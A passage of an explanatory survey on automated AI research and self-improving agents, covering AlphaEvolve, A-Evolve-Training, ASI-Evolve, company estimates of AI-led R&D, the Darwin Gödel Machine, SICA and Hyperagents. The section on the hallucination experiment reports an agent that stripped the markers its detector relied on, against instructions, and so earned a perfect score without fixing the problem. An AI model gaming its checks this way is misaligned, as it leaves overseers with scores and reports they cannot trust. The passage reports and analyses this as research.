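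All three agents in ResearchArena scored lowest on experimental rigour, out of the nine qualities that reviewers assessed. The claim that AI has nearly mastered the execution of research therefore also needs qualifying. A good experiment requires more than working code, so the share of code that Claude writes at Anthropic overstates how much of the research process AI can carry out reliably.

Researchers have tested how well agents choose a research direction much less than how well they carry out the research, because most benchmarks provide the question. ResearchArena specifies a field, and MLReplicate supplies hypotheses and an experimental design. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) leaves more to the agent. Its discovery tasks, drawn from published papers, describe an unsolved problem but withhold the method and the outcome. Even there, someone else has already decided that the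 problem matters. A direct test would let agents choose their own problems and track whether other researchers found the results useful, which could take years.

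## AlphaEvolve and automated training: search that improves its own tools

Unlike the AI Scientist, the coding agent AlphaEvolve has already helped develop the models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent sped up the training of Gemini. Other systems now search for better ways to train models, with little or no human help during a run. In all these cases, though, people chose what the search should improve.

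### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The starting program is usually a naive solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

1. It picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
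2. Language models propose changes to the code. Google DeepMind uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more considered suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best working programs go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the fitness function, and AlphaEvolve does run a standard evolutionary loop, except that a language model edits the programs instead of random mutation. This is a big improvement because most random edits to a program break it. To avoid filling the database with variants of one early success, AlphaEvolve can evolve several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

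One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Starting from a minimal code skeleton, AlphaEvolve designed much of an optimisation procedure over 15 mutations, and that procedure then found the new method. This kind of improvement to a search tool makes people think of self-improvement.

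Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, but other users have found it much harder to specify what they want. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

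### Gains in the systems that train Google's models

Google has used AlphaEvolve on many parts of its infrastructure. The table combines results from 2025 with those in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A kernel is a small routine that does one heavy calculation on a chip.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| Job scheduling in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
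| A matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used kernel | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification (extra data written for each request) |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days of search instead of months of human work |

The gain from a faster kernel is limited by the kernel's share of training time, which can be estimated from the two figures for the Gemini kernel. If that share is f, making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saves f × (1 − 1/1.23) of the total training time. Setting this equal to 1% gives f ≈ 5%, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

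AlphaEvolve also helps design Google's AI chips, called TPUs. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of them. By May 2026 Google was regularly using it to design the next generation, and had put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs, which the company's chief scientist called counterintuitive, into the silicon.

Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. But users still have to provide the starting algorithm and define how to score the candidates (Mitchell, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, 2026). Meta has a similar system. In one case study in *KernelEvolve* (2025), it made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development from weeks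 to hours.

### A-Evolve-Training

A computer can test a kernel quickly by checking its output and timing it, but testing a training recipe requires training a model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that tested training recipes without human help for four rounds over several weeks. It worked on post-training, the stage in which developers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of data. The system trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron to score highly in a public competition on logic puzzles.

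People first built and checked a working training set-up. In each round, eight identical coding agents each started from a fresh copy of it. One reran the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new data mixture or training schedule. The agents edited code and data, launched training jobs and fixed failures. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search policy for the next round. The meta agent could not edit its own standing instructions, which Shi and colleagues call a constitution.

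The agents kept no memory between rounds. A winning recipe never replaced the original set-up and was kept only as advice in the search policy. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed because unnoticed changes accumulated and made results impossible to compare.

| Round | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
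| Starting set-up | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final 0.86 placed the system 8th among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the top human score of 0.87. The agents had found that the model was weak on equation puzzles, and in the third round they raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. The meta agent concluded that the development score had become misleading, so for the fourth round it asked for changes that might improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the development score.

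Shi and colleagues' claim that the loop changed what counted as evidence seems too strong, because people had already made the leaderboard authoritative in the constitution and told the meta agent to watch for a gap between the two scores. The system did real research work when it detected the gap, traced it to one type of puzzle and changed its approach. But with only the internal score, the loop would have rated the third round as its greatest success.

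The leaderboard is also not a fully independent test, because the system used its scores between rounds to plan. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, on one model and one benchmark. They have since used the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human entries to compare it with. They report no tests of whether the 30-billion-parameter model got better or worse at anything besides the puzzles, so the experiment gives no evidence for or against unintended generality.

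### ASI-Evolve

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) searched for improvements to network architectures, training data and learning algorithms. Their system extends a loop like AlphaEvolve's with a "cognition base", which supplies ideas from the research literature, and an analyser, which condenses the logs of each experiment into lessons for later rounds.

In the architecture task, the system had to improve on DeltaNet, an alternative to the attention mechanism in most language models that uses less compute. It trained small versions of its designs and tested the promising ones at a larger size, where 105 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 over 14 accuracy tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet, while the weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. The best design's gain of 0.97 points was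 nearly three times that of Mamba2, a strong human design.

For data, the system wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of text. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 over 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the original text. Four multiple-choice tests account for almost nine tenths of this gain, and on all four the model trained on the original text had scored little better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. The model may have learned more facts, or it may just have learned to answer questions in this format.

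The work on learning algorithms bears most directly on generality. The search scored reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics, with a language model also judging their quality, and found ten that beat a standard method called GRPO. Xu and colleagues then tried these on a larger model and added tests in areas such as finance and coding. Three of the algorithms did significantly better in every area tested. This shows that a narrow score can select for broader improvement, since the search measured performance only in mathematics. The broader gains were hardly unintended, though, because a learning algorithm is supposed to work on many subjects and the team went looking for them.

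The search relied heavily on what people already knew. Xu and colleagues traced where each architecture came from and classed 10.1% of all architectures as novel, but only 6.6% of the 105 successful ones. The rest drew on the cognition base or on the system's earlier experiments. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, says in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that people always propose an experiment's purpose and core ideas.

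### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish estimates of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5.

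Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, with its own models doing the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of researchers' tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For four to eight hours of work, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also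 reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The method appears in an earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and this could raise or lower the rate. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026), OpenAI also warns that researchers may now delegate different tasks than they did in March, so better agents may not explain all of the increase.

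Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable, because the first is an estimated share of all its research work and the second is an estimated success rate on tasks that people chose to hand over. Neither figure shows how much faster models are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate this from inside Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so it is hard to judge how long the faster progress could continue.

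In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees the data from OpenAI as a reason for doubt. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. Even if he is right and agents reliably handle only short tasks, research can still speed up a great deal, because a large part of it consists of short tasks.

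People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### From better tools to open-ended growth

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or the process of improvement. AlphaEvolve's work on kernels is bounded. A faster kernel has to do the same calculation as the old one, so it gives a model no new abilities, and the chip limits how fast it can get. Google can use the time saved for more training, but any new abilities then come from the training.

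A better training recipe changes what a model can do. A search might select recipes by their results on logic puzzles and produce a model that is also better at planning or persuasion, though no one tested for either. This is a plausible route to unintended generality. But one such gain would not amount to open-ended growth, because the search itself would be no more capable than before.

That would change if the model trained by one search ran the next. In A-Evolve-Training, every round starts again from the same set-up, and the design has no step in which the new Nemotron model replaces the agents. AlphaEvolve's improvements do feed back into it, but slowly and through people. Engineers adopt a kernel, Google trains a new Gemini, and AlphaEvolve later runs on that model. Whether such cycles would speed up or fade depends on how much each one adds and whether computing power becomes the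 bottleneck.

Even a fast loop of this kind might only produce an excellent solver of logic puzzles. To keep growing in breadth, the system would also need to choose new things to improve and find reliable ways to measure them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of something close to this. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the failures were in judgment, which a better evaluator for kernels or puzzles would not fix.

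Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that self-modifying AI will make itself superintelligent. In *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 essay for the European Parliament, he argues that intelligence increases only when the right challenges demand it, that it needs the right structure, and that each advance requires extensive testing. The systems described here fit his argument quite well. People set every challenge, and testing used the most resources, with each candidate taking hours in ASI-Evolve's architecture search and up to days in A-Evolve-Training. These are reasons to expect slow growth, but they don't prove that growth has a limit, and a company with enough chips can test many candidates at once. Bentley's point about challenges is also a reason to expect growth, since research at an AI company gives its agents a steady supply of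 hard and varied problems.

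## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and A-Evolve-Training improved kernels and training recipes, but their coding agents never rewrote themselves during a run. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code if it first proved that the rewrite was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, also rewrites its own code, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful.

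### Schmidhuber's proof requirement

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and may be quite bad at it. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u that defines success. Typically, u is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step t to its last step T:

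u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where r is the reward at each step and E averages over what might happen.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only if it has proved that

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the old code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher might still find. The proof therefore shows that switching now has higher expected reward than keeping the old code while searching for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The proof also covers later self-modifications, because the reward expected from the new code depends on the rewrites that code later makes.

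The machine does not always need to calculate the two utilities. If a change would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to make, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth making.

This guarantee depends on the axioms, which must be consistent and must describe the environment correctly. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and with limited time it also misses those whose proofs are too long. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rules out nearly all improvements to real AI systems. For example, even a seemingly obvious improvement to a coding agent, such as a tool for running tests, may confuse the underlying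 model, depending on how that model was trained.

Even a working Gödel machine's proofs would not establish whether it had become more general. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving an improvement in utility is different from proving that an agent can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Designers would know that each rewrite increased utility as they had defined it, but not what else the rewritten machine could do.

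### What a test score leaves out

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evaluates each rewrite by running the new agent on a set of programming tasks. The score shows how many tasks the agent solved in that run. It does not guarantee that the agent will produce good rewrites in turn, or that no better rewrite was available.

Zhang and colleagues fill part of this gap by assuming that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because rewriting its code is itself a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds by measuring how well the scores that guide a search predict the success of an agent's descendants. For the DGM and a similar system called SICA, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A search guided by these scores can therefore favor agents whose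 descendants do poorly and pass over mediocre agents whose descendants would do very well.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants so far. Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 2 of 20, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A scores higher on its own, but B ranks higher because its pooled result is 18 of 30, compared with 8 of 30 for A. The pooled measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks they used.

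They also prove that, in an idealised case where proofs require no resources and tests are repeatable, knowing exactly how well each agent's descendants would turn out is enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The DGM instead relies on benchmark scores, which provide little of that knowledge.

### How the DGM works

A run begins with one simple agent. In the main experiment, this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real issues in Python projects, often by changing several files. Polyglot has shorter exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, usually with one file to write.

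The loop ran 80 times on each benchmark and produced one new agent each time:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software developer.
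3. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents so far attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the outer loop discards it.

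On Polyglot, a child agent had to solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach the second and final stage, which had 50 tasks.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, an archive might hold three agents:

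| Agent | Share solved (a) | Working children (n) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 × 0.2 = 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but the loop has already picked it four times, so B is now the most likely parent. Before A had any children, its chance of being picked was 61%. C is unlikely to be picked, but its chance never falls to zero, so it could still serve as a stepping stone.

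In the diagnosis step, o1 receives the benchmark's private tests for the failed task along with the log, so its suggestion could in principle lead the parent to write answers into its own code. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that would help with any codebase, and they found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

An agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow. Everything else stays fixed: the weights of the foundation model, the diagnosis step run by o1, the benchmark tasks and their scoring, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. *Hyperagents*, which makes more of the process editable, notes that the diagnosis step was written for coding and so limits what the DGM can achieve in other fields. Because Python can express any computation, an agent could in principle write code to train a new model for itself. Zhang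 and colleagues left that for later work because of the cost and complexity.

### Results and ablations

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the starting agent and the best agent on all of Polyglot, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets of tasks, so the best agent probably did better on the smaller set because the search selected agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks, not because the tasks were easier in general. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks used for selection.

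To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

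Removing the archive lowered performance the most, because one bad change then hampered every later one. This is a rather weak baseline, though, since few engineers would keep building on a version they knew to be worse. The search that always built on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the version with the full archive still scored about 10 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot.

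The version in which the starting agent made every change shows how much self-improvement contributed. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary search over agent designs. Self-improvement's contribution was still substantial, and there is some evidence that improved agents were better at making changes. In the full DGM, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

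These comparisons involve few runs. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there seems fairly stable. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the full DGM also had the advantage of more than twice the spending. Its best agents also cost more per task than the starting agent, and some of their higher scores may reflect extra computation.

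A competent engineer might have made similar changes. The agents extended their editing tool to show selected lines and replace one piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also added a check that rejected solutions that were empty or changed only test files, and then made the agent try again. Later agents produced several solutions and used a model to pick the best. The text-replacement tool was an important stepping stone, as many successful agents descended from the one that introduced it.

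The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two changes, at iterations 4 and 56, that lowered the score. A search that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line at iteration 4. As with EQU in Avida, one successful route passed through worse versions, though other good routes might not have needed to.

At the time, the result was close to that of the best human-designed open-source agent. OpenHands, the leading open-source agent with a score checked by the SWE-bench team, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. Agents now score higher. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 68.3% on the 60 tasks that the DGM used for screening, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before any search. Its search, which lets an agent learn from several failures at once and from agents in other lines, raised the score to 78.3%. *Self-Evolving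 Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several other systems that score between 71% and 78% on SWE-bench Verified.

Better models have probably raised SWE-bench scores more than self-modification has, since a small model now starts well above the score the DGM reached after two weeks. But searching over scaffolds can still help. On Polyglot, the search by Liu and colleagues raised the same small model's score from 50.8% to about 93%.

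### SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described a similar system, SICA, a month before the DGM appeared. The best agent so far reviews the records of all earlier agents, then proposes an improvement and implements it. SICA never branches from a weaker agent. It ranks agents by a weighted score, with half the weight on the benchmark score, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on short running time.

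SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. The score was 47% at iteration 9 but only 27% at iteration 13, then rose to 53% at iteration 14. Robeyns and colleagues think the low starting score partly reflects their five-minute time limit, since much of the early gain came from editing files faster. The 53% is not directly comparable with the DGM's 50%, because of this time limit and because the DGM was tested on a different, larger set of tasks.

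They also found that the first few ideas in a run strongly influenced the later ones. If an early agent fixated on caching open files, for example, later agents tended to propose variations of that idea. A single run could therefore get stuck on a poor idea. The DGM's archive and random choice of parents should reduce this problem.

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA), and found little improvement. The starting agent could pass questions to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which by itself scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The whole agent averaged only 76%. In many runs the main agent just handed the question over, and the researchers suspect that the reasoning steps SICA added interfered with the model's own reasoning. The scaffold had more room to help with long coding jobs, where an agent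 must find files, edit them and run tests, than with questions that the model could already answer well alone.

### How far the improvements transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agents with other models and on the benchmark that had played no part in their selection. In each row of the table, the model stays the same and only the scaffold changes:

| Scaffold evolved on | Test | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
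|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements are general, but the evidence is mixed. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench transferred very well, gaining 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as many as the 16.5 gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot hardly transferred. With the two Claude models it solved about three more of Polyglot's 225 tasks than the starting scaffold, which could easily be chance, and on SWE-bench it gained only 4.5 points. This is probably because SWE-bench requires careful work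 across many files, and tools built for that also help with short exercises, while tools built for short exercises help less with large projects.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. Zhang and colleagues evolved one agent only on Polyglot's Python tasks, then tested it on the other languages. It did much better than the starting agent and about as well as an agent evolved on all the languages.

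Later work also gives mixed results. Liu and colleagues evolved scaffolds on Polyglot and then tested them, without further changes, on parts of two harder benchmarks. The scaffold evolved with the search method from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 13.3% and raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual slightly, from 41.7% to 43.3%. The scaffold from their own method improved both scores, to 26.7% and 55.0%. The small drop on SWE-bench Pro may be noise, but the results still show that a large gain on the tasks used to select a scaffold doesn't guarantee any gain elsewhere.

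Only the tests on other benchmarks or programming languages are fair tests of what a search adds. The tests with other models included tasks that had counted toward selection, so they may overstate the gain. The fair tests show some real transfer, but only among programming tasks, and the designers wanted better programming. Nobody checked whether the DGM's agents had also improved at, say, planning a business or persuading people, so the results provide no evidence of unintended generality and only weak evidence against it.

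Such a test may not have found much. Better editing tools, second attempts and a step that picks the best answer mostly help the frozen model use skills it already has. New tools can add something the model lacks, such as exact calculation, and a coding agent can write tools for many purposes. But the DGM keeps tools that help fix software, so its selection wouldn't favor a tool that helps only with something else.

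In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 19.0% against 20.0%. In the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5%, well above what the search had achieved with the older model. The starting scaffold had evidently been limiting the newer model's performance. As with the AI Scientist, an estimate of what the system can do may become outdated as soon as someone swaps in a newer model.

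### Objective hacking in the hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the DGM to fix the problem of false entries in its own logs. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long context, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the false log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed.

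The researchers set the DGM to reduce these hallucinations. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task it could earn up to one point for a log without made-up tool use and, only after that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average, out of 2. To detect made-up tool use, the software added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it had imitated a tool call.

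Two agents stood out across 150 iterations. One scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and it removed claims about tool use from the text if no tool had run. This partly treats the symptom, but it keeps false results out of later steps. The other agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. It removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and did not solve the problem.

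This is a clear case of objective hacking, and the score alone would have ranked it above the honest solution. People discovered it by reading the code changes, which the archive keeps for every agent. Comments in the new code describe the edit as recording tool calls in a more structured way, so it may have begun as routine tidying that happened to disable the detector. The search would have favored it either way, because selection depends on the score, not the reason for a change.

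Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them. The researchers do not report how much more frequent it was. Hiding the functions did not prevent the perfect score, because the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. A test for unexpected abilities could fail in the same way if it relied on records that the agent being tested can change.

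## Hyperagents and other successors: editing the improvement procedure

Self-improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) depends on the overlap between programming and self-modification and on a fixed diagnosis step, both of which suit only coding. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself means editing Python. *Hyperagents*, by a team at Meta and several universities, tries to remove both limits by letting agents rewrite the procedure that improves them.

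### One editable program

A hyperagent is a Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including its own instructions and tools. Because it can edit itself, it doesn't need a separate agent to improve it. That agent would need its own improver, and so on without end.

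DGM-H combines hyperagents with the DGM's search. The starting hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls a foundation model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also read the results of earlier agents and see how many iterations remain. Each iteration follows the DGM's loop, except that the parent's meta agent itself chooses what to change and can edit the whole program.

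Agents can change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and how often they call the foundation model. The model itself, the tasks, the scoring and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed in the main experiments. It is nearly the same as the DGM's, but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far, so a score that stood out early in a run counts for less later.

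In a side experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In all five runs, they wrote versions of a standard formula that gives a bonus to options tried less often. The best agents averaged 0.491 over two domains with the editable rule, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people. The experiment showed that agents can edit part of the outer loop, but it found no clear benefit, since none of these differences was statistically significant.

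### Results in coding, paper review and robot reward design

The team ran each method five times and reported medians. On the coding benchmark Polyglot, DGM-H improved from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. These gains are similar to the DGM's, although nobody had designed DGM-H for coding.

Other runs optimised two further domains together for 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which the software then uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search asked for functions that make the robot walk forward, while the final test asked for functions that raise its body as high as possible. These are the scores on the final tests:

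| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The starting meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive: each agent replaces its parent | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step rewritten by hand for these domains | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

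The starting agent scored 0.0 in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model could not judge papers. One version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so roughly half the papers had actually been accepted, and random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 may therefore come from fixing the format. DGM-H's lead over the human-designed reviewer is more informative, but the test had only 100 papers, and DGM-H's confidence interval (0.590 to 0.750) includes the reviewer's score of 0.630.

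The same problem affects the ablations. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs produced no usable paper reviewer. The full system reliably produced one, while the reduced versions usually did not. The robot results are easier to interpret. The human-designed reward function rewards the robot directly for height, and the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. DGM-H almost always found reward functions that made it jump instead. This is real transfer within a domain, since reward functions that teach walking do not produce jumping.

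DGM-H was not significantly better than the hand-adapted DGM in either domain. Its main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite the diagnosis step for each new kind of task.

The logs show that the meta agents, without being told to, built a tracker that compared recent scores with older ones and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, they noted that an accurate reviewer had been too harsh, and in a later one, that an attempted correction had gone too far, producing a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers. They also added a warning for when nearly all predictions were the same. After it flagged the version that accepted 99% of papers, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

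### Imp@50 and the transfer to mathematics grading

To find out whether the meta agents had learned something general, the team tested them on a task that had played no part in the earlier runs, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The grader must label each solution incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct.

The team's measure, improvement@k or imp@k, captures how well a meta agent M can improve a task agent A in k attempts:

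imp@k = S(A*) − S(A),

where S is the score on test tasks and A* is the version with the best score on separate validation tasks. If A scores 0.10 and the best of 50 new versions scores 0.45, for example, imp@50 is 0.35. M stays fixed throughout, so the measure reflects how good it already is at improving agents, not what it might still learn.

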